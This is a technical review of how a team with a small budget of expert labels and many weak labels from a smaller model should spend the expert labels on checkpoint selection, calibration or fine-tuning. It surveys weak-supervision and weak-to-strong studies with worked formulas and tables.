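Wrong labels can still rank classifiers correctly. Suppose the weak labels are wrong at rate e, and a classifier with accuracy a makes its mistakes independently of theirs. If there are only two possible answers, the classifier agrees with a weak label when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The difference in agreement between two classifiers is then (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂). As long as the weak labels are right more than half the time, the more accurate classifier also agrees with them more often. If the labels are wrong on 20% of snippets, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.2 points. To detect the smaller gap, the team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many here. Ten thousand weak labels would therefore rank the two classifiers about as reliably as 3,600 gold ones.

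*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives theorems that support selecting models with noisy labels, and concludes that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for this purpose. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022), however, found that accuracy on small sets correlated only weakly with true accuracy. It also points out that the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label depends on error rates that nobody knows in practice.

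Collecting more weak labels solves the problem of noise, but it does not make the mistakes independent. The student has trained on the supervisor's labels, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Let r be the share of the supervisor's correct labels that the student matches, and c the share of its wrong labels that the student copies. Then

accuracy = (1 − e)r + e(1 − c)

agreement = (1 − e)r + ec

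and for two candidates

difference in agreement = difference in accuracy + 2e(c₁ − c₂)

When a student learns more of the task from correct labels, r rises, and accuracy and agreement rise by the same amount. When it copies more of the weak labels' mistakes, c rises, and agreement rises by as much as accuracy falls. If two checkpoints differ only in how many mistakes they copy, selecting by agreement with the weak labels picks the less accurate one.

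Here is an example with 1,000 snippets, of which the small model labels 800 correctly.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weak labels matched, out of 800 | 765 | 785 |
| Wrong weak labels copied, out of 200 | 85 | 165 |
| True accuracy | 88% | 82% |
| Agreement with the weak labels | 85% | 95% |

The earlier checkpoint is 6 points more accurate but scores 10 points lower on the weak labels. More weak labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. About 75 gold labels would identify the better checkpoint with 95% probability if the two disagree on 10% of snippets, the smallest disagreement these counts allow. Much smaller differences between checkpoints can also reverse their order. With the same small model, a checkpoint that is 2 points more accurate than another will score lower on the weak labels if the share of the small model's mistakes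 it copies is more than 5 percentage points lower.

The formulas may also explain why stopping on weak labels recovered part of the gain for Burns and colleagues. If a student also begins to lose correct answers late in training, r falls, and the student's agreement with the weak labels can fall too. Measuring agreement can therefore reveal that kind of decline, but agreement also rises when the student copies the weak labels' mistakes.

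Errors in validation labels have reversed the ranking of real classifiers. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared image classifiers on data where 40% of the training and validation labels were wrong, with errors that depended on the image. One classifier had a true accuracy of 69.9% but scored 45.9% on the noisy validation labels. A less accurate classifier scored higher, so a team relying on those labels would have deployed the worse of the two.

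The accuracy lost by choosing the wrong model varies widely. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used a noisy substitute for the true labels to pick the best model from each of 18 collections. The chosen model was 1 to 16 points less accurate than the best model in its collection, with a median gap of about 3.7 points.

### When rules supply the weak labels

Zhu and colleagues tested the choice of whole configurations, including the stopping point. Their eight datasets cover news topics, sentiment in reviews, types of question, relations between things mentioned in a text, and the recognition of names. The weak labels came from sources such as keyword rules. They tried five training methods, all on the same language model, RoBERTa-base:

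- plain fine-tuning on the weak labels
- BOND and COSINE, which train the model further on its own predictions
- L2R, which learns how much weight to give each weak label
- MLC, which learns to correct the weak labels

Each method's configuration was chosen with gold validation labels or with weak validation labels from the same sources as the training labels. A third option was to draw five configurations at random, using no validation labels. L2R and MLC also use validation labels during training, so they cannot run without them, and their results do not measure selection alone.

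Zhu and colleagues measured each model's relative gain over the weak labels themselves. For example, if the rules that produce the weak labels are right 70% of the time and a model trained on those labels is right 77% of the time, the gain is 10%. Every method improved on the weak labels when its configuration was selected using gold validation labels. When weak validation labels were used instead, the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen configurations.

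The formulas above suggest a reason. A keyword rule makes the same mistake whenever its keyword appears, so a model can easily learn it. Because the same rules label the validation set, selection on that set favours models that have learned the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the number of gold validation labels from 5 to 50 per class, or from 50 to 500 sentences for recognizing names. A handful was usually enough to beat the weak labels, and the gains levelled off at around 30 labels per class, or 200 sentences. The code team has two classes, so 30 per class would be only 60 labels. But on IMDb's film reviews, four of the five methods kept improving as the validation set grew, while on CoNLL-03, a dataset of names in news text, its size made little difference to most methods. In these experiments, selecting with gold labels clearly beat selecting with weak labels, although training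 on the same gold labels often gained even more.

In a study by EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, students still outperformed their supervisors on most datasets when weak labels were used to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on labels from a model with 0.5 billion, and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out weak labels. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and on the other four all the models were almost perfect. EleutherAI normally included the confidence term in training, which may have led the students to copy fewer mistakes. The experiment did not test stopping on gold labels, so the accuracy lost by stopping on weak ones is unknown. EleutherAI concludes that results vary so much between datasets that people supervising superhuman models would still need a more reliable source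 of truth to check that a model had generalised as intended.

### When the stopping point matters

Some students do not need early stopping. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) analyses a linear student that fits every weak label exactly. With too few weak labels, the student does no better than guessing, but with enough, its accuracy approaches 100%. In a simplified task where the supervisor was right 85% of the time, Oh and colleagues found three outcomes, depending on the number of weak labels.

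- With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them and remained about as accurate as its supervisor.
- With 2,000, it again fitted them all but ended up better than its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on and then got worse as training continued.

Early stopping was therefore essential only when weak labels were abundant. A similar trend appeared when students trained for a fixed 300 epochs, or passes through the data, on modified images of handwritten digits. Their accuracy rose from 84.6% with 500 weak labels to 88.5% with 1,500, then fell to 86.6% with 2,500. With 50,000 weak labels, the code team may well be in the range where early stopping matters, but we can't be sure from these numbers because that range depends on the task and the network.

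In other cases, no stopping point or setting will help. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) simulated students with better and worse pretraining. Students with good pretraining soon outperformed the supervisor, but lost their advantage if fine-tuning went on too long. Those with poor pretraining never outperformed it, so they had no good checkpoint to select.

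*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a related result for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, its labels contain noise that a student with a suitable penalty can filter out. When the student has more parameters than training examples, its penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some supervisors no such range exists. If the supervisor's penalty is optimal or too large, a student of the same kind can't do better at any setting. A student whose penalty suits the structure of the task better can still beat a perfectly tuned supervisor, and better pretraining might produce such a penalty. The code team's large model may have this advantage because its pretraining is much broader than the small model's.

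### Choosing without any held-out labels

Many studies of noisy labels don't adequately address how a team would choose a checkpoint. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most report either the best test accuracy during training or the average over the last few epochs. A team would need gold labels to find the best epoch, so the benchmark also reports test accuracy at the epoch chosen with noisy validation labels. The difference between this and the best accuracy is the most that choosing the epoch with gold labels could add.

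Several rules estimate when to stop training from the training process itself. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) proposed one that gave accuracy about 2 to 7 points higher than stopping based on a validation set of 6,000 images. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the validation scores, which is a more serious problem when labels are wrong.

Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani (2022), in *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*, propose a rule for when to stop training. They train two copies of a model from different random starting weights and track the angle between the copies' final-layer weights, after adjusting for differences in the earlier layers. The angle shrinks quickly at first, and the rule stops training when it starts to level off. On two image datasets with noisy labels and two search-ranking datasets, the rule usually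 gave better average results than the other stopping rules they tested.

Label Wave, the method in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025), needs only one copy. It tracks how much the model's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next, and stops training when they change least. This usually happens just before the model begins to fit the wrong labels too closely.

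These rules, like the gradient rule of Mahsereci and colleagues, may miss a small model's systematic mistakes. Two copies of the student could learn the same mistake, and their predictions could then stop changing. Label Wave would also have to check predictions more than once per epoch to catch the declines that Burns and colleagues saw within a single epoch.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses another rule to choose hyperparameters without difficult validation data. It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to estimate how likely the model is to be right. It picks the setting for which the probe's confidence varies most on easy questions, and reports that this variation correlates well with performance.

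*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar et al., 2026) tested label-free selection on a larger scale. AI agents wrote programs that train image classifiers from a few correct labels and many unlabeled images. In 12 settings (six datasets with two label budgets each), the program with the best label-free score fell 1.9 to 24.1 points short of the best program the agents had found, and the gap exceeded 10 points in seven settings. Label-free selection among methods designed by people did no better, with gaps of up to 42.7 points. One reason is that some label-free scores assess only a network's internal representation of the images, so they cannot distinguish programs that use the same representation in different ways.

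Using a few correct labels for selection did not always help. When the agents held back a small labeled set to guide their search and choose the winner, regret reached 47.3 points on a dataset of eye scans. Reusing the same labels may have contributed.

Lin and colleagues then kept the selection labels out of the search, using half of the label budget for training and the other half only to choose among the finished programs. When they picked the items to label at random, this raised accuracy by 26.1 points on the eye scans and 10.0 points on a driving dataset, compared with training on the full budget and selecting without labels. On the other four datasets, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.8 points. Their selection labels came from the test set, which slightly inflates the measured benefit of selection. The agents' programs also differed far more than neighbouring checkpoints do, so the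 code team's gains from early stopping will probably be smaller.

### What gold labels add to the best label-free rule

None of these experiments compares gold selection, weak selection and the label-free rules on the same weakly supervised students. Together, they suggest that gold selection usually helps modestly but occasionally helps a great deal. Burns and colleagues measured a gain of 5 to 15 points of PGR over weak-label stopping. In the code example, that would be about 1 to 3 points of accuracy, and a better training method would put the team at the lower end of that range. With keyword rules, or with candidates as varied as the agents' programs, selection without gold labels can do no better than chance or lose more than 10 points.

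The team cannot tell which situation it is in from unlabeled snippets. It can measure how often a student agrees with the small model, but not how many of those agreements are copied mistakes. Li and Cai prove a similar limit on choosing among weak supervisors, though with m supervisors the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

Large failures also take few gold labels to detect. If the label-free choice is 20 points worse than an alternative and the two disagree on 30% of snippets, the team needs about 20 labels to detect the gap with 95% probability. It needs about 50 for a 10-point gap with 20% disagreement. The team should therefore use its first few dozen gold labels to compare the label-free choice with a few very different candidates, such as a much earlier checkpoint or a student trained with the confidence term. After that, further selection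 can gain only another point or two.

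## When does training on the expert labels do better than selecting with them?

Selection can only return one of the classifiers the code team already has, so gold labels beyond the first few dozen improve its result little. Training on the same labels can produce a classifier better than any of those, but it can also produce a worse one when there are only 40 or 50 labels to learn from. The choice therefore depends on how many gold labels there are, and Zhu and colleagues looked for the number at which training starts to do better than selection.

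### Selection against gold training alone

The experiment compared two uses of the same gold labels. One was to choose the settings and stopping point for COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods tested. The other was to train RoBERTa-base on the gold labels alone, with either ordinary fine-tuning or one of three methods that adjust only a small number of parameters (LoRA, adapters or BitFit).

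COSINE did better with fewer than about 5 gold labels per class. Gold training usually overtook it between 10 and 20.

| Task | Gold labels at which gold training was ahead |
|---|---|
| Sentiment and question type (Yelp, IMDb, TREC) | 10 per class |
| News topics (AGNews) | 20 per class with adapters, but LoRA still trailed by about 1 point |
| Relations between things in a text (SemEval, ChemProt) | 10 to 20 per class |
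| Names in news text, 4 types (CoNLL-03) | 50 sentences |
| Names, 18 types (OntoNotes) | 400 sentences |

OntoNotes took the most labels, but 400 sentences are still only 0.3% of the weakly labeled examples that COSINE trained on.

The gold-trained models did this with one fixed configuration and no tuning. Their training loss had usually levelled off within 300 of the 6,000 steps, but on these tasks the extra steps did not hurt accuracy on new examples. This matters because a team that trains on all its gold labels has none left for deciding when to stop.

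Ten labels per class would be only 20 of the code team's 200 labels, so on tasks like these the team should not reserve a large gold set for selection. Security audits may differ from film reviews, though, because RoBERTa was pretrained on a lot of text in which people say what they like and dislike, and probably on much less about missing length checks.

### Weak training followed by gold training

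The code team can train on its gold labels without discarding the weak ones. Zhu and colleagues trained models on weak labels and then on gold labels, and the second stage usually improved the model, even with 5 gold labels per class.

Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels gained the most from the extra stage of training on gold labels. With 50 gold labels per class, it matched or beat COSINE and L2R on every task with far less computation. L2R gained less, and its scores on Yelp and OntoNotes fell. It already learns from the gold labels while training on the weak ones, so training on them again may have added little.

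The weak labels also became less useful. With 50 gold labels per class, or 500 sentences for the name datasets, training on weak labels and then gold labels was less than 1% better than training on gold labels alone for six of the eight datasets.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the comparison on the six datasets that do not involve names. In their selection arm, they used the gold labels only to decide when to stop plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

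| Dataset | Gold labels per class | Selection only | Gold training only | Weak, then gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 86.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 |
| AGNews | 50 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 5 | 84.3 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Yelp | 50 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 5 | 81.9 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| IMDb | 50 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 5 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 81.5 |
| TREC | 50 | 67.8 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
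| ChemProt | 5 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| ChemProt | 50 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 5 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| SemEval | 50* | 83.7 | 85.5 | 91.6 |

*SemEval's gold set has only 178 sentences for nine classes, so the true number is about 20 per class.

With 5 labels per class, selection beat training on gold labels alone on all six datasets, by 6 to 19 points, but with 50 it lost on all six. Going from 5 to 50 labels per class raised the selection arm's score by about 2 points on average and the sequential arm's by about 8. By this rough measure, an additional gold label after the first few per class adds much more when used for training than for selection.

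With the fewest gold labels, training on them can lower accuracy. On AGNews, with 20 gold labels in all, the second stage lowered accuracy by about 4 points. On IMDb, with 10, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Zhu's own results also showed practically no gain on these two datasets. The weak labels helped more in the repeat than in the original, still adding 2 to 6 points on three of the six datasets at the larger gold budget.

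### Why contradictions teach the most

Zhu and colleagues then tested which gold labels matter most in the second stage by varying the share that matched the weak label for the same example, while holding the number of gold labels fixed. Performance was best when around 50% matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. Training on gold sets in which every label contradicted the weak one still worked well on most datasets, though not on TREC.

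This is probably because a student that has just been trained on weak labels already gives the weak label for most examples. If the specialist agrees with that label, the student's error is close to zero and its weights barely change. Any change may reinforce a bad rule, such as treating every snippet without a notoriously dangerous function call as safe. A snippet that the small model labeled safe and the specialist labeled unsafe produces a large error and gives the student an example where the rule fails.

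In a random sample of 200 snippets, specialists will correct about 60 of the small model's labels if it is right 70% of the time, but only about 20 if it is right 90% of the time. The better the weak labels, the more gold labels the team has to buy to get the same number of corrections. It can't buy gold labels only for the snippets the model got wrong, because it doesn't know which those are until the specialists have checked.

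### Harder tasks and better rules

Replying to Zhu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues argue that weak supervision looked poor because the test tasks were too easy and the rules that supplied the weak labels were badly written. Real tasks often have dozens of classes, very uneven class sizes, or subject matter that only an expert can judge. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called BoxWRENCH from such tasks and looked for the point at which training on gold labels alone catches up with the better of two weakly supervised arms, selection only and sequential training.

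On four of the six older datasets, this crossover point was below 200 gold labels. On Banking77, where the model recognises which of 77 requests a bank customer is making, it was above 1,000.

| Gold labels | Weak, then gold training | Gold training only |
|---|---|---|
| about 60 | 56.5% | 23.6% |
| 125 | 66.7% | 37.8% |
| 250 | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 84.9% |

A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is about 13 per class, which is within Zhu's range of 10 to 20. Counting labels per class therefore removes much of the disagreement between the two papers. The total still matters to a team that has to pay for the labels, because the cost depends on it.

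The crossover was also above 1,000 on Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. The gap was small throughout, at 2.5 points with about 360 gold labels and 0.2 points with 5,805.

The Claude9 task is to find unfair clauses in online terms of service, using rules written by a law graduate student. More than 90% of the sentences fall in one class, so 200 gold labels include fewer than 20 for the other eight classes combined. With all 200, sequential training scored 0.58 and gold training alone 0.35 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The crossover point is unknown because no more gold labels were available. Plain accuracy was almost identical, at 91.4% and 91.3%, but macro-F1 matters more for finding rare unfair clauses. The same may be true for the code team if few of its snippets are insecure.

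Better rules also raised the crossover. For ChemProt, which covers relations between chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience and rewrote some of the existing rules, for example to account for the distance between the two names in the text. Among the examples the rules covered, the share labeled correctly rose from 55% to 63%. The crossover, measured by F1, rose from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600.

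Writing good rules also takes gold labels, which the crossover points don't include. The rule-writers worked from 250 correctly labeled examples for Banking77 and Amazon31, and from 24 for Claude9. The omission matters most for Banking77, where sequential training on 250 gold labels reached 75.2%. With the rule-writers' 250 included, it used 500, and gold training alone reached the same 75.2% with 500. By that count, the weak labels added nothing at that budget, although sequential training would still do much better than gold training alone at smaller budgets if the rules already existed. Zhang and colleagues show that rules can be reused. They translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English, applied existing English rules, and found crossovers above 1,000 labels without writing any new rules.

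The BoxWRENCH results support using weak labels more strongly than they support using gold labels only for selection. The weakly supervised arm that usually came out ahead used the gold labels to decide when to stop training and then trained on them. When Zhang and colleagues ran COSINE with gold labels for selection only, it did slightly worse than gold training alone on Amazon31 and Banking77 and slightly better on Claude9. Another method, ARS2, designed for imbalanced classes, gave almost the same crossover points as the main experiments. Selection alone may still be competitive on some of these tasks, but its results are much weaker than those of the arm that also trained on the gold labels.

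### Two thousand labels for cleaning or for training

A budget study in *CAVA* (2026) seems at first to favour holding expert labels back from training. The task was to classify small photographs into 10 or 20 classes. The weak labels were complementary labels, an unusual kind that names a class the image does not belong to. A quarter of them wrongly named the true class.

The method holds back 2,000 gold images and uses them to find wrong labels. It compares each weakly labeled image with the gold images. If the image looks most like the class its label rules out, the label is probably wrong, so the method treats it as an ordinary label for that class. The student trains on the cleaned set of 50,000 images and never on the gold ones. This tests the claim that labels can be more useful outside training than in it, although the method uses the gold labels to correct other labels rather than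 to choose between configurations.

What the comparison shows depends on what the method uses to judge whether two images look alike. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Use of the 2,000 gold labels | 10 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network from scratch | 71.5 | 43.1 |
| Clean the weak labels, with a network trained only on the same 2,000 images | 75.2 | 49.2 |
| Clean the weak labels, with CLIP | 87.9 | 67.4 |
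| Clean the weak labels, with a network trained on 50,000 gold labels | 91.6 | 75.3 |

The second row is a fair comparison because both arms train from scratch and use the same gold labels. Cleaning beats direct training there by about 4 and 6 points. The headline result, in the last row, is a lead of 20 and 32 points, but it relies on a network that had already learned from the true label of every image in the training set, so it does not show what 2,000 gold labels can do.

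The comparison in the third row is also lopsided because the cleaning arm used CLIP, a network that other researchers had pretrained on captioned images without any of these labels, while the training arm had no pretrained network. *CAVA* has no arm that trains on the 2,000 labels using CLIP. It does report the error rate of a simple classifier that uses CLIP to compare each gold image with the other gold images and assign it to a class. That classifier was right on about 89% of images with 10 classes and 70% with 20. The full method, with its 50,000 weak labels, reached 88% and 67%.

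The two sets of figures come from different test images, so the small difference between them means little. Still, most of the advantage over direct training seems to come from CLIP rather than from keeping the gold labels out of training. The study gives no reason to hold labels back if a team has a good pretrained model, though a team that has to train from scratch has more reason to use them to clean its weak labels.

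### Adding weak labels to gold ones in medical imaging

Most of the experiments so far used keyword rules as the weak source. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) used a model, as the code team does. BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical figures and their captions, labeled medical images without any training on the task. Smaller image classifiers then trained either on gold labels alone or on a mix of gold labels and BiomedCLIP's weak labels. The experiment doesn't compare selection with training, but it locates the point where adding weak labels to gold ones stops being useful.

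They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The results below are for lymph node slides that may show breast cancer.

| Gold labels | Gold only | Gold plus 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
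| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

BiomedCLIP's own AUC was about 0.84. Students with many weak labels stayed close to that figure until they had thousands of gold labels, while the gold-only students passed it between 50 and 100 labels. The crossover came between 20 and 50 gold labels on photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 on chest X-rays. These counts exclude the separate gold images used to decide when to stop training.

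The harm beyond the crossover comes partly from how the labels were mixed. Every example counted equally, so 100 gold labels among 50,000 weak ones carried 0.2% of the weight in training. Sequential training ends on the gold labels and should suffer much less, which fits Zhu's finding that the weak stage seldom did damage. Two training methods that reduce the influence of suspicious labels also recovered a good part of the loss on skin lesions. With 1,000 gold labels, one of these methods raised the mixed arm from 0.624 to 0.755, though training on the gold labels alone reached 0.854. The crossovers are therefore a reason to limit the influence of weak labels relative to gold ones, rather than to discard them.

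Based on their results, Xu and colleagues propose training one student on the gold labels alone and another mainly on weak labels, then comparing them on held-out gold labels. Their rule is to add weak labels only if the gold-trained student does worse. It correctly predicted whether adding weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 tests on the skin and chest images, including all 30 in which the effect was clearly larger than the noise. In four of the 42 tests, the student trained mainly on weak labels was also the model whose benefit the rule had to predict, so the rule could not fail. The rule was less consistent with only 10 or 20 gold labels, when as many as one in three repeat runs gave a different answer.

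The rule is itself a form of selection, since it uses gold labels to choose between two candidates. A few dozen labels can be enough for this choice because the candidates are very different. A team that intends to train on most of its gold labels may still want to set some aside for this purpose.

### What moves the crossover point

Xu and colleagues' theory gives a useful formula for the simplest case. Suppose that the error of a model trained on n gold labels is

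error = α/n^β + ε

where ε is the error that remains with unlimited gold labels, α sets how much error there is to remove, and β sets how fast additional labels remove it. Suppose too that the best weakly trained student has an error of δ + ε, so δ is its distance from the ceiling. Gold training catches up when the two errors are equal, which happens at

n* = (α/δ)^(1/β)

In the code example, the ceiling was 88% and the weakly trained student was right on 79% of snippets, so δ is 9 points. Suppose that 100 gold labels alone would give 74% and that β is 0.5. Then α is 1.4, and training on gold labels would match the weakly trained student at about 240 labels. The code team's 200 labels would give 78%, just short of that. If a better weak-to-strong method closed half of the student's remaining gap to the ceiling, matching it would take about 970 gold labels, four times as many. These inputs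 are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the quality of the weakly trained student.

That quality depends first of all on the weak labels. The crossover came early on skin lesions because BiomedCLIP had only sorted them into malignant and benign, while the task had eight diagnoses. The pattern of mistakes also matters, not just their number. Xu and colleagues replaced BiomedCLIP's labels on the lymph-node slides with correct labels, 27% of which they had flipped at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. Students trained on these scored 0.94 to 0.96 instead of about 0.85, because random mistakes largely cancel out and BiomedCLIP's did not. On chest X-rays, students trained on the randomly flipped labels did worse than those trained on BiomedCLIP's, because most findings are rare and the false cases created by random flips far outnumbered the true ones.

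The choice of student also matters, although Xu and colleagues found little evidence of this. Across six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters, the best scores with weak labels and at most 50 gold labels all fell between 0.841 and 0.865. Five of the networks were pretrained on everyday photographs and one had no pretraining, so they had learned little about tissue slides that could help correct BiomedCLIP's labels. When pretraining enables a student to outperform its supervisor, δ is smaller and the crossover occurs at a higher number of gold labels.

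Tasks with more classes need more gold labels, as Banking77 and OntoNotes show, because the model has to see examples of each class. Rare classes also raise the number needed. The crossover can vary widely between labels within one task, which an average doesn't show. For the 15 chest X-ray labels, it ranged from 50 gold labels to more than 5,000. The extreme case was the label for a healthy patient. BiomedCLIP's score for abnormality was used as the weak label for all 15, so the weak labels tended to rank healthy patients below unhealthy ones, with an AUC of 0.28. Adding them raised the average over all 15 labels but made the model worse at recognising healthy patients. The code team could have a similar problem if its small model is good at spotting one kind of vulnerability and systematically wrong about another.

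The effect of pretraining on the crossover is less clear, because pretraining helps both arms. A better pretrained model needs fewer gold labels to learn a task, which lowers the crossover, but it also learns more from weak labels, which raises it. Zhu and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base with versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words. With little pretraining, the model learned the weak labels' mistakes faster than the correct pattern and struggled to become more accurate than the weak labels at any point in training. With full pretraining, the model at first predicted the correct labels more accurately than it predicted the weak labels it was training on.

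Zhu and colleagues expect weak supervision to hold up better in languages that have no strong pretrained model, because a model would learn less there from a few gold labels. *CAVA*'s results on images are consistent with this. But when Zhang and colleagues switched ChemProt to a model pretrained on scientific papers, the crossover moved up instead of down. Their weak arm could also train on the gold labels, so the better model may have helped it learn from both kinds of label. How pretraining affects the crossover is therefore unclear, and probably depends on which arms one compares.

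### How few labels a strong model may need

RoBERTa-base dates from 2019, and current models have learned far more before any fine-tuning. If a current model can already tell secure code from insecure code, the gold labels, like the weak ones, are needed only to specify that task.

A simplified calculation shows how few labels that could take. Suppose the model computes 1,000 features of a snippet, one of which separates secure from insecure code 88% of the time, while the others are no better than a coin flip. On 50 gold labels, the best of the useless features would score about 73% by chance, while the useful one would score 88% on average, so 50 labels would almost always be enough to find it. Training of this sort is much like selection, except that the candidates are inside one model and take no extra work to produce. Real fine-tuning is more complicated, because the useful knowledge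 may be spread over many features, and adjusting all the weights leaves more room to memorise.

The results for language models are similar. Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Averaged over seven language tasks, this was clearly worse than fine-tuning on correct labels for their smaller models, but it became competitive for the largest. Prompting with a few weak labels also became competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence term did better. Mallen and Belrose found that adding a few-shot prompt before fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 points for the same spending on labels.

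Zhu and colleagues compare two results on AGNews, their main exception. A prompting method by Zhao and colleagues (2021) reached 85.9% with four labeled examples in total, while COSINE reached 84.2% with 20 gold labels for selection and tens of thousands of weak ones for training. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3, a much larger model than RoBERTa-base, so the difference has more to do with the models than with how each study used its gold labels. The comparison is relevant to anyone who can now choose the larger model.

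A few labels are enough only if the model already has the ability the task requires. Without further training, GPT-4o did well on Zhang and colleagues' product review task, though some of the reviews may have been in its training data, and poorly on unfair contract terms and chemical relations. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better on the latter two. The same limit still applies to any task at the edge of a model's abilities, and expert labels are hardest to get for those tasks.

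### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies tests the choice the code team faces. A direct test would start both arms from the same weak labels. One arm would train many configurations and use the gold labels only to pick the best. The other would train a single configuration, fixed in advance, and then continue training it on the gold labels without using them to choose anything. No such experiment seems to have been published. In both Zhu's and Zhang's work, the sequential arm used the gold labels for selection before training on them, so its lead over selection alone measures what training adds to selection, not how well training would do in place of selection.

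The published results still give a partial answer. In Zhang and colleagues' repeat of Zhu's experiment, with the larger gold budget, the sequential arm beat selection alone by more than 4 points on five of the six datasets. Selection would be the better use of the labels only if a fixed recipe lost all of that lead. It would lose some, because its weak stage might stop at the wrong time. In the code example, Burns and colleagues' results imply that stopping with weak labels instead of gold ones loses about 1 to 3 points.

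The loss may well be smaller after gold training. Plain fine-tuning, COSINE and L2R differed widely after the weak stage but much less after the gold stage, and the same could happen with good and bad settings of one method. The team can also skip the weak stage if it goes badly wrong. With the larger gold budget, gold training alone beat selection on all six datasets.

On easy tasks with two classes, 100 or 200 gold labels are very probably more useful for training than for selection, while 10 are more useful for selection. For numbers between 10 and 100, or when the classes are many, rare or specialised, the existing experiments don't establish which use is better. Either use could be better for the code team's 200 verdicts, depending mainly on how much its large model already knows about insecure code and how many of the 200 snippets are insecure.

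## Is there a middle course between selecting and fine-tuning?

Many methods fall between selecting and fine-tuning. Picking one of 20 classifiers uses about 4 bits of information from the gold labels, while fine-tuning uses the labels to adjust billions of weights. In the methods between these, the student still learns mainly from the weak labels, and the gold labels are used to fit something smaller, such as an alarm threshold or an estimate of how often the small model is wrong.

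### Fitting few numbers or many

Suppose the code team uses n gold labels to fit k numbers. Its expected error is then roughly

error = bias + c × k/n

The bias is the error that would remain if the team knew the best values of those k numbers exactly. The other term is the error that comes from estimating them from only n labels, where c depends on how noisy the labels are. Fitting more numbers can lower the bias but raises the estimation error.

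| What the gold labels fit | Numbers to fit | What more gold labels cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold or a temperature | 1 | A student that ranks snippets wrongly |
| A table of the weak labels' error rates | 2 for two classes, 90 for ten | Errors that vary within a class |
| Weights over five weak supervisors | 4 | Mistakes that no mixture of the five removes |
| A classifier of which weak labels to trust | Thousands or more | Snippets with no correct weak label to keep |
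| A weight for each weak label | 50,000 | Patterns that no weak label teaches |
| The whole student | Billions | Very little |

The counts in the lower rows overstate the number of gold labels needed, because pretraining has already set most of the student's weights close to useful values, and methods that weight every example don't choose all 50,000 example weights freely. The order of the rows still gives a fair idea of what a team can hope to fit with 20, 200 or 2,000 gold labels.

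### One temperature or threshold

A classifier gives each snippet a score, z, and converts it into a probability that the snippet is insecure. In large networks these probabilities are often too extreme. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommend temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T before the conversion:

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−z/T))

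A score of 3 gives a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The team picks the T that makes the specialists' verdicts most probable. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a simpler rule in which the team chooses T so that the classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy on the gold labels. The team then needs the specialists' labels only to estimate that accuracy. With 200 labels, the estimate, and so the average confidence, would typically be off by about 2.8 points.

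Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. But it helps the team decide which verdicts to double-check.

Correcting a model's confidence after training can make selection easier, though. Guo's team trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. During part of the training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting its loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A team that stopped at the lowest loss on its gold labels would have missed that improvement. It could instead keep the most accurate checkpoint and correct its confidence afterwards.

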